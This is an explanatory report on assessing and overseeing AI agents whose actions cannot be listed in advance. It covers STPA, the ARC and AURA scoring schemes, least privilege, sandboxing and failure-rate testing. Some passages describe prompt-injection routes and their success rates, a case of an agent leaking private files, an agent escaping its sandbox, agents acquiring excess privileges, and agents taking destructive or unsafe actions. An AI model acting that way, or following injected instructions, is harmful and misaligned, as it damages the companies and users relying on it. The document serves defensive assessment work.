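# Risk assessment and oversight for AI agents with open-ended action spaces

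## What an AI agent can do and why its actions cannot be listed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, over many steps. A language model by itself takes in and produces text, but when it is connected to a program that runs commands, opens web pages or writes to a database, its output can change things outside the conversation. Most agents so far work on software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, write, run and repair programs. Other agents assess insurance claims, answer customers' questions or book freight.

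According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent gets a goal and has to work out the steps, whereas a conventional AI system gets a task it can finish in one exchange or a few. This makes agents useful, but it also means that nobody who has to approve an agent, supervise it or account for its mistakes can list beforehand everything it might do.

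### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), an Australian government-funded report, describes an agent's working cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat. The model plans, and a surrounding program called the harness turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how Codex works. The model receives a prompt containing the user's request and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to a program or service, such as a shell command, a web request or a database write. The software carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a message to the user instead of a tool call. One turn can contain hundreds of calls, and no programmer fixes their order,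 because each choice depends on all the results so far.

In a hypothetical case, a company gives a "storage agent" a shell (a text interface for running commands on a computer) and the credentials for its cloud account, and tells it to free space in the company's file storage. The agent lists the folders by size and finds four terabytes of what look like old backups. It checks when anyone last opened them, finds that nobody has in the past year, and deletes them. This single attempt at the task, from instruction to stop, is called a run, and the ordered record of what the agent read, reasoned and did during it is the run's trajectory. In another run, the same agent might compress log files, or empty a folder named "tmp" that the payroll program depends on. The credentials allow all of these actions, whether or not the company would have agreed to them.

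### Counting the possibilities

An agent's action space is everything it could do with the tools and permissions it has. If its only tool looks up the status of an order, one sentence covers the action space. An open-ended action space is one that nobody can list in advance, and it takes surprisingly little to get there. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and takes 50 steps. Any of the 20 can come at each step, so the number of possible sequences is

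20^50 = 2^50 × 10^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^65.

A program that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 10^56 seconds to check them all, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The count also leaves out each call's arguments, which specify details such as which file to delete. If the company's storage holds a million files, the storage agent can delete any of 2^1,000,000 different sets of them, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

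These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect, because nearly all of those sequences are nonsense that no working agent would produce. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), ten runs of the same short task gave on average between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences, depending on the model. An assessor therefore has far fewer than 10^65 sequences to consider, but it is hard to find out beforehand which sequences the agent might produce, including those that occur once in ten thousand runs.

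Tools can often do more than one thing, so sorting actions into kinds (reading, writing, deleting) doesn't make the list manageable. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool with the right access tokens. Removing the Drive tool would still leave the other two routes.

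A shell or code interpreter widens the range of actions further, because the agent can write a program, which is a new action that no list of tools contains. An assessor cannot always tell what the program will do by reading it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and the same limit applies to whether it will eventually delete a file. Pustozerova and colleagues add that agents combine tools, data sources and other agents while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing.

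### Which tools agents have

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has made the largest count of agent tools so far. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting tools to agents. A language model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. The model also separated narrow-purpose servers, which give access to one constrained service, from general-purpose ones, which let an agent control a browser or run arbitrary code.

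| Measure | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same share, for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with detectable AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
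| Servers with tools for making payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

Only 36% of the tools developers have published are action tools, so the shift is mainly in what people install. Software and IT work accounts for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration, though finance has more high-stakes tools than the general pattern suggests.

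The overlap between the two trends matters most to an assessor. Of all downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% were of servers that let agents act. The risks of a tool that transfers cryptocurrency are fairly clear, but a browser can fetch a file the agent needs or a piece of malware, so an assessor learns very little about risk from seeing a browser on a list of tools. Stein concedes that the method cannot meaningfully classify what agents do with general-purpose tools, and that it will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

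The download figures may mostly show what developers are trying out, because an installed server may never receive a tool call. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. Human experts agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action, but only 72% of the time on general versus narrow purpose, so the rise from 41% to 50% depends on the less reliable label. The count also leaves out private tools, so it is a lower bound on what agents can reach.

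### Why the same task gives different runs

Even a complete list of possible actions would not show which ones an agent will take, and these vary from run to run.

Part of the variation comes from random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. To isolate this effect, Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. For each pair of runs of a task, the similarity of the two tool sequences was

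1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) ÷ (length of the longer sequence).

If one run goes "list, check, delete" and another goes "list, delete", they differ by one edit and the longer has three steps, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average similarity over all 1,140 runs was 0.87. The share of argument values that two runs had in common at each step was lower, at 0.69. Of the runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

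Runs with more consistent tool sequences also succeeded more often (90.2% against 61.2%), while variation in arguments had no significant relation to success. Yagubyan calls the argument variation benign, and in these tasks it probably was, since "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact in a lookup that ignores capitals. But when the storage agent runs a delete command, the argument is the folder to delete, and a different folder can mean losing the payroll data. The models in the experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

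Engineers can turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token, but runs still differ. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to the provider's computers, which round the model's numbers to save memory, process requests in batches and spread them over many machines. Across three identical runs of a database benchmark, GPT-4o's success rate varied the most of the three models tested, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points.

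The agent's surroundings also change. Each tool result goes back into the prompt, so a new file in a directory listing or a server timeout changes the input to every later choice. According to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), such small differences can make runs diverge even with random sampling turned off. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose testing for this by running a set of tasks, running them again with the data fields reordered, the dates reformatted or the tools returning errors, and dividing the new success rate by the old.

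They do the same when instructions differ slightly. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" ask for the same thing, and an agent that handles one but fails at the other is hard to rely on. Vague requests make agents less consistent even when the wording stays fixed. In Yagubyan's experiment, agreement on arguments fell from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on requests such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. An instruction to free some space is similarly vague. Better models may not remove the problem quickly. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

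Variation between runs is not harmful in itself. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) treats different trajectories as unproblematic if they leave the process in the same relevant state. For example, it makes no difference to the company if two runs of the storage agent delete the same expired backups in a different order. The company should be concerned about the one run in a thousand that deletes something else, and how concerned depends on what that run deletes.

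### Risk and the sign-off problem

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Rabanser and colleagues write it, for an agent that might break a rule, as

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where the second term is the average severity of the violations that occur. They score a minor violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a grave one at 1. An agent that breaks a rule in a minor way in 4% of runs then has a risk of 0.01, and so does an agent that does something grave in 1% of runs. Few companies would be indifferent between the two. Rabanser and colleagues accordingly keep safety out of their overall reliability score, on the ground that an average hides rare catastrophes.

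In practice, an assessor builds such a figure from a list of things that could go wrong, with a probability and a severity for each. If the agent's action space is open-ended, the assessor cannot make this list. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so one successful demonstration provides little evidence about the probabilities.

Conventional sign-off depends on predictable behaviour and a full list of the system's possible activities. Rabanser and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically and works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Ordinary corporate risk management is less strict, but Reid and colleagues describe it as requiring an assessment of each new activity before deployment, with everything within the activity's scope listed. A broad agent's possible activities cannot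 be fully listed. Reid and colleagues report that many agents therefore never get past the experimental stage, because assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise, but they do not say how many.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) rejects judging any AI system as safe or unsafe in general. It argues that safety assurance needs an intended use, because the harms people will accept in a school differ from those they will accept in a hospital. A general-purpose agent has no single intended use.

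Deployers usually respond by narrowing the agent until it fits the procedure. Reid and colleagues found this among companies whose agents deal with the public. Such an agent might extract set items from submitted documents, or follow a handbook of standard procedures and decline to answer when it finds no relevant source. Deployers can also fix the order of execution. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), a harness that did this made tool sequences and outputs nearly identical across runs, though the wording of the plan the model wrote beforehand still varied. Other deployers limit the length of a run. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of deployers restrict their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. Ten steps with 20 tools still allow about 10^13 sequences, but a person with enough time can check the result properly before the next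 ten steps.

Narrowing the storage agent might mean replacing its shell with a single tool that deletes files older than 90 days from one temporary folder. An assessor could describe that agent completely and approve it in an afternoon. But the agent would never find the four terabytes of old backups, and a scheduled script could do the same job. Consumers don't face this trade-off because they can install a broad agent such as OpenClaw without a risk department's approval.

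Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the broader agent by either approving its plan for each job or letting it build up a record as an apprentice does, although nobody can hold an agent accountable as they could an apprentice. A company that wants the storage agent to keep its shell and credentials needs to work out how to assess the risk without a list of actions, and how people and automated systems can oversee the agent while it runs. It also needs to decide what should count as an incident, given that the next run of the same task may go differently.

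## Assessing risk from permissions and possible losses

An assessor can find out what an agent is able to access without predicting what it will do. The storage agent could issue its commands in far too many sequences to list, but all of them use the same cloud credential, and the cloud account has a record of what that credential allows. The assessor can start from that record, name the losses the company would not accept, and work out the conditions under which the permissions could lead to those losses. This method requires a complete record of permissions, which is harder to get than an assessor might expect.

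### From permissions to losses

The record of an agent's permissions should come from the company's access-control systems, because the agent's instructions are a poor guide to what it can do. An agent told to "free some space" may have a credential that also lets it read every file, change who can open a folder and turn off backups. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents obtain permissions for many resources through many control mechanisms, so the assessor usually has to check several systems.

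*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can set limits: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the tool accepts, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to a sub-agent. The storage agent's shell has no limits at any of these levels.

The established method for working back from losses is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and used in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, look for parts that break. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents also happen when every part works as designed. For example, when the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs, the leg sensors produced false signals, as engineers knew they would.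 The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. An AI agent causes a similar accident when it correctly runs a permitted delete command on the wrong folder.

In the first of STPA's four steps, the analyst asks everyone with a stake in the system what they value and turns each value into a loss, such as "staff go unpaid". The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving causes, such as "the agent misreads a folder name", out of them. The hazard "no recoverable copy of a record exists" covers every sequence of commands that could erase the record, including those nobody has thought of. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that a recoverable copy of every record must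 exist.

In the second step, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, which STPA calls control actions, to the thing it controls and receives feedback from it. The company's engineers control the storage agent by instructing and stopping it, and the agent controls the storage by moving and deleting files. Drawing the loops shows the flaw in the agent's reasoning about the old backups. The agent deleted them because of accurate feedback that nobody had opened them in a year, but people rarely open backups until something has gone wrong.

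The third step is to identify how each control action could cause a hazard. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the possibilities: a controller gives a command it shouldn't, fails to give one it should, gives a command too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The storage agent could delete a folder that the payroll program uses, or leave a full disk alone until payroll can no longer write to it. It could delete last month's backup before the new one has finished, or keep deleting files after it has freed enough space.

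In the last step, the analyst writes scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen, or why a safe one might have no effect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) does this for a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One of the unsafe actions is telling the agent to stop only after the damage has occurred. A slow decision procedure or an alert waiting in a queue can cause this even when no component fails.

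A full analysis takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Counting each shell command separately would produce far more, so the analyst has to group commands by effect, such as "remove data" or "send data out". Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft candidate scenarios, and concede that this can skew which ones an analyst considers. They also expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same documents.

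### Rating the losses and changing the permissions

AI developers don't publish the operational data needed to estimate each scenario's probability and severity, so Carlucci and colleagues declined to take this conventional next step. An assessor who also lacks the data can instead rate three properties that depend mostly on how the company has set up its systems.

Reversibility is how fully the company can undo an effect, and at what cost. The assessor can check whether the storage keeps old versions of files and then restore one as a test. Blast radius is how many systems, records or people one action can affect, and the list of permissions gives its upper limit. The chance of interception depends on timing, since people can prevent a harm only if

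time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm occurs.

Carlucci and colleagues question a 30-minute monitoring delay among the controls that AI developers have described publicly. An agent that deletes 100 files a second would delete 180,000 in that time.

For the storage agent, the assessment might look like this:

| Loss | Hazard | Reversibility | Blast radius | Chance of interception | Change |
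|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loses records for good | No recoverable copy of a record exists | None | Up to a million files | Low, as deletion takes seconds | Replace deletion with a move to a 30-day quarantine folder |
| Staff go unpaid | Payroll lacks files it needs | High if the files still exist | All employees | Medium, if payroll reports errors before payday | Exclude payroll's folders from the credential |
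| Outsiders read confidential files | Private files are open to the public | None once someone has copied them | Everyone the files describe | Low, as nobody watches sharing settings | Remove the right to change sharing, and block outbound traffic |
| Company cannot recover from a later fault | Backups are off | Partial, as missed backups stay missing | All files | High, if staff check settings daily | Remove the right to change backup settings |

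Removing a permission is the strongest change because it applies to every sequence of commands the agent could run. The quarantine folder keeps the agent useful, but it frees no space for 30 days and requires a separate job for the final deletion.

Other losses call for a rule about where data may go or which action must follow another. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to colleagues. The paper derives two rules from such losses. No email may contain details that are private from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee directly after each change to an event.

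Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to check each tool call against these rules. It would block some data flows and sequences of calls, require others, allow safe ones automatically and ask the user about the rest. So far they have tested this only in a formal model. An analysis program searched every possible run up to a fixed length and found leaks without the rules but none with them. A working version would also need each tool to label its data as private or public, and the Model Context Protocol offers only minimal, optional labels.

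### A framework based on capabilities

STPA has to be done from scratch for each system, which is a lot of work for an organisation with hundreds of agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a procedure that takes less work, the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, in which developers pick risks and controls from a shared register. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

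The framework describes an agent by its components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how several agents connect, which roles and access each has, and what the organisation monitors. The 13 capabilities are kinds of action the agent can take on its own, such as running code, managing files, making purchases or sending official communications. Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyse capabilities rather than tools because tools overlap so much.

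Each risk in the register combines one of these elements with a way of failing and a resulting harm. The agent may fail, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may malfunction. The draft register has 46 risks, including the unintended deletion of files or data. Its controls against this kind of loss include withholding write access unless it is strictly necessary, requiring human approval for destructive changes, and keeping old versions of files. Some controls are mandatory, some are standard practices that a developer may adapt, and some are for high-risk systems.

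A developer declares the agent's capabilities, looks up the matching risks and rates each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Risks that reach the organisation's thresholds on both scales need explicit controls. Khoo and colleagues apply this method to an invented research agent with 38 applicable risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten risks remain, and the developer has to adopt or adapt 17 controls. Their second invented agent builds web apps for people who can't program. Its lower thresholds leave 25 of 48 risks, though 48 is two more than the published register contains.

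For the app-building agent, they rate the deletion of database tables or files at 3 for impact, because the app never leaves a staging environment, and at 4 for likelihood. They justify the 4 by citing a deletion by Replit, another coding tool, but describe such failures as relatively rare and not easy to reproduce. Another assessor could reasonably rate the likelihood at 2, and the risk would then fall below the threshold and need no explicit controls. The loss of all of a company's records would also need none if an assessor rated it 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. Requiring both scores to meet a threshold keeps the list of risks short by excluding rare catastrophes, which a deployer of the storage agent should worry about most.

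### AURA's gamma score

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score individual actions, either before deployment or while the agent runs. AURA, short for Agent Autonomy Risk Assessment, uses a language model to read the context of an action, propose dimensions of risk such as privacy or consent, and give each a score between 0 and 1. People can correct the scores and weights. The gamma score is

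γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p(c|d) × s(c,d)),

where s(c,d) is the action's score on dimension d in context c, p(c|d) is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u_d is the weight of the dimension. The context weights within each dimension add up to 1. Dividing by the total weight of the dimensions puts every action on a scale from 0 to 100:

γ_norm = 100 × γ ÷ Σ_d u_d.

Suppose the storage agent wants to delete the folder named "tmp". Two facts about the context matter: no second copy exists, and the payroll program also uses the folder. With invented scores and weights, the calculation is:

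| Dimension | Weight | No second copy (weight × score) | Payroll uses it (weight × score) | Sum | Contribution to γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 5 | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.82 | 4.1 |
| Cascading impact | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Privacy | 2 | not applicable | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

Gamma is 6.1 and the total weight is 10, so the normalised score is 61. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest approving actions automatically below 30, adding safeguards between 30 and 60, and sending anything higher to a person, so the deletion goes to a person. If the company moves one unit of weight from reversibility to privacy, the score for deleting the same folder falls to about 54 and the agent may proceed with safeguards.

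The averaging can also hide a serious problem. An irreversible deletion that scores 1 on reversibility and 0 on four other equally weighted dimensions gets a gamma of 20, which is low enough for automatic approval. Satta Chiris and Mishra therefore also calculate the variance of the scores, which is 0.16 here (the maximum is 0.25). They recommend a targeted review when gamma is low and variance is high, but their sample thresholds use gamma alone. A deployer would need to add a rule that escalates any action with a high reversibility score.

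The paper's own example is an agent that fills in a sign-up form on an untrusted website. This action gets a normalised score of 0.58 (here on a scale of 0 to 1), so the agent stops to confirm the user's email address and identity. The paper gives scores for consent, autonomy and reversibility but not for the other two dimensions, and it omits the weights, so readers cannot check the result.

### Whether the scores predict harm

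There is no good evidence yet that either scheme's scores predict harm. In their own comparison of frameworks, Khoo and colleagues describe ARC as having "no empirical evaluation yet". Satta Chiris and Mishra report no test of gamma against later losses. Such a test would involve scoring many actions beforehand, recording what went wrong, and checking whether the high-scoring actions caused more harm. Testing the scores against severe losses would take a long time because such losses are rare.

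The scores that go into gamma may also be unreliable. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models respond differently to statements with the same meaning, and conclude that in most contexts a model alone cannot evaluate risk reliably. Human review may help, but they don't measure how much.

The evidence for STPA is better, but it suggests only that the method is good at finding ways for a loss to happen, not that it can be used to estimate how often one will. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many more. In some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts' knowledge, and only STPA identified its cause. These reports come from the method's proponents and mostly concern conventional engineering. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that the hazards they found for coding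 agents occur in practice.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that this kind of analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst draws, and that the more detailed it is, the more likely people are to wrongly assume a system is safe because it passed.

### Least privilege and sandboxing

According to the table for the storage agent, outsiders cannot receive files once the company has blocked outbound traffic. That is true only if the block works, so somebody has to enforce the limits that the assessment depends on.

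Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access the job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of limiting access task by task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies set access by role instead, because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. An agent cannot misuse a credential that the company never issued, however capable the agent is.

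It is difficult to derive permissions from a vague request such as "Free some space", which does not name any folders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the right set of permissions for a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

Agents left to choose their own tools often pick ones with more privileges than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an experiment with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents did this in over 30% of cases. Agent software gives companies little help in limiting these privileges. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a program called IronClaw that has just four broad permissions for tools. In a survey of 21 papers and systems, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that few let users edit or revoke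 a permission after granting it, though most commercial agents do.

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. It restricts what the agent's programs can reach without credentials, such as the host computer's files or the local network, whereas least privilege restricts what the agent can reach with its credentials. One control in Khoo and colleagues' register is to run agent-written code only in an isolated environment that blocks network access by default. Companies can also enforce limits with a classifier, a model that judges whether each action is acceptable, but its judgments are sometimes wrong.

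### Where the assessment breaks

Permissions that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in which an attacker's instructions led an agent to read private files and then post them in a public code change. Coding agents routinely need permission both to read private files and to publish code changes. An assessor can't check every sequence of actions but can check combinations of permissions. A list of 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which are tedious but possible to check.

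The search is harder when different agents hold the permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a way to analyse, at the design stage, how the permissions of a company's agents may combine across organisational and security boundaries. This works only while one company controls all the agents, and Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses that control when its agents work in an environment it shares with other organisations.

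An agent can also gain permissions during a run. If an old backup contains the password to the customer database, the storage agent can reach that database even if it isn't on the assessor's list of permissions. Withholding a credential helps only if no folder the agent can read contains a copy. To correct the list, the assessor has to search everything the agent can read for credentials, add the systems they open, search those too, and repeat until there are no new systems to add. For a company's main file storage, the list could grow to include most of the company's systems. A simpler solution is to stop the agent from reading file contents, since it can find old backups from names, sizes and dates.

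A sandbox may have bugs or wrong settings, and agents sometimes escape it, as a long-running OpenAI model did. An assessor can allow for this by rating each possible loss twice, once assuming the sandbox works and once assuming it fails. If a loss is acceptable only when the sandbox works, the company needs a second barrier, such as keeping powerful credentials off the machine that runs the agent.

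Limits can also loosen over time. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to permissions could pile up and staff could remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, each time for a sensible reason. They inferred this pattern from public documents and have not observed it. They also found that AI developers' published frameworks name the controls that enforce access and sandbox policies, but not who writes those policies. They recommend that auditors track the number and age of exceptions.

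Finally, restricting an agent makes it less useful. Doshi and colleagues accept this and limit their method to agents with one task, because precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent are hard to write. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that evaluations of least-privilege schemes should measure the legitimate actions they block, the burden on users and the delay, as well as the attacks they prevent. A restriction can also create a new risk. If the storage agent cannot read file contents, nobody can use it to steal passwords from the files, but it also cannot tell that a folder named "old" holds this year's contracts, and may remove it. The company can restore the folder from quarantine, but it has to run the agent to measure how often this mistake happens.

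## Estimating behaviour by testing samples of it

To find out how often the storage agent mistakes this year's contracts for old files, the company has to run it many times and count the mistakes. This estimates a behaviour rate, the probability that an agent does a given thing in a run under stated conditions. The rate depends on those conditions. If the agent removes the contracts in 2% of runs on a store full of misleading folder names, the rate on a tidy store is probably lower, but the company would have to test that separately.

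### How a test works

The tester first chooses scenarios, each of which combines an instruction with a situation in which the agent could do harm. For example, the agent might be told to "free 500 GB" in a store whose largest folder is named "old" but contains the company's contracts. The most realistic environment for the test is a full copy of the company's storage, but this is expensive to build and must be properly isolated, since some agents have reached real systems during testing.

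Simulating tools takes less work than setting up real ones. In ToolEmu, an early example published by Ruan and colleagues in 2024, a language model stood in for the tools and made up their results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, use a program called Petri in a similar way, with one model playing both the user and the tools while another is tested. They found that the simulating model could invent suspiciously convenient tools or return obviously fake results, so they built a more realistic version by copying the tools and context management of Claude Code.

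The tester runs each scenario several times and grades the runs. Software can grade the final state by checking whether the contracts still exist. This takes little effort, but it misses an agent that tried to delete them and lacked permission. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that outside safeguards can prevent visible harm while the agent keeps attempting violations. Grading the whole run reveals such attempts, but usually requires a language model as the judge. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a set of tests for models that control robots, uses software to check the simulator's state throughout the run, so an unsafe state counts even if the robot later corrects it.

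A judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are real failures and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 100 harmless runs, ten times the number of real failures. Souly and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of AI safety research, and when people reviewed a sample of the runs flagged by the model grader, every one was a false alarm. People can correct false alarms this way, but they will not find the failures a judge missed unless they also review runs it passed.

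### Tests with attacks: Risky-Bench

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that order food, deal with shops and book travel. It turns general principles, such as protecting the user's interests, into 15 rules about behaviour that a grader can observe. It then alters ordinary tasks to try to make the agent break a rule, by changing the user's request, the agent's surroundings (such as a product description), its memory, the results its tools return, or its system instructions. The benchmark has 750 tasks, 50 for each of these five routes in each of the three domains. In one task, false product information leads an agent to order food containing an allergen, even though the agent has recognised the user's allergy.

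GPT-4.1 graded the complete trajectories, and two people checked each verdict and corrected fewer than 5%. The attacks succeeded in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on which of the seven agents was tested. Zheng and colleagues then added the rules to the agents' instructions and repeated the food-delivery tasks. The success rate of attacks through user requests fell from 20.3% to 4.6% on average, and the rate for attacks through the surroundings fell from 11.1% to 4.4%. Tampered tool results still worked 45.3% of the time, and tampered system instructions worked 43.4% of the time.

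These are success rates for attacks, so a company can't estimate from them alone how often its agent will fail in ordinary use. It would also need to know how often someone attacks the agent, and by which route. The tested agents also ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Tests without attacks: AURA-Eval

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) studied risks that arise when nobody is attacking the agent. Their benchmark is separate from the AURA scoring scheme. They took 157 recorded trajectories, cut each one off at a critical decision, and asked the model under test for its next thought and action. They also made versions that each changed one feature of the situation, such as how many people the action affects, whether anyone can review it first, or whether it is reversible. This produced 1,249 test items.

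Some of the items come in pairs that share a goal but differ in whether any action can achieve it while avoiding the risk. For example, the storage agent might have to free 500 GB from a store with 500 GB of duplicates, or from one that contains only irreplaceable records. In the second case, it should stop, ask or propose something else. If the test included only the second store, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

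| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models did worse when there was no safe way to carry out the request. Frontier models then most often proposed an alternative, whereas open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) more often carried out the request. Of 86 cases that models had handled safely, 45 became unsafe when nobody could review the action beforehand. In one scenario, models that had held back from sharing customers' personal data shared it once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. Some companies would consider that approval sufficient, so the measured rate depends partly on what the grader considers safe.

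The judges agreed with human reviewers about safety in 66 of 84 sampled cases (78.6%). Errors at this rate make small differences between models hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that appears in all 20 models.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the storage agent completes n test runs without removing anything it should keep. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

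(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a failure rate above the estimated upper bound would complete all the tests without a failure less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
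| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show this. 10,000 clean runs would be very reassuring to a company whose storage agent runs once a night, but much less so to a developer whose model is widely deployed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

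Small chances also add up within a run. If each step has a 0.01% chance of failure and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

Over 50 steps the same calculation gives 0.5%.

### Why the formulas usually mislead

The steps of a run are rarely independent. If the true average chance of failure per step is 0.01%, the share of 1,000-step runs that contain a failure can be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. It is 0.01% if one run in 10,000 fails at every step and the rest never fail, and 10% if no run fails more than once. But a chance measured over short runs may not hold for later steps. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites research in which models made more mistakes when their earlier responses contained mistakes. If failures become more likely in this way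 as a run goes on, the risk over 1,000 steps could exceed 10%.

Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks either. If the company's 10,000 clean runs consist of 100 tasks run 100 times each, and the agent either always or never fails on a given task, the repeats add nothing. The company then has only 100 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. Most agents fall between this extreme and full independence. Alt's 11,480 robot runs cover only eleven tasks, so Alt bases the margins of error on differences between tasks. Shang and colleagues similarly calculate their margins from the original trajectories rather than the 1,249 items derived from them.

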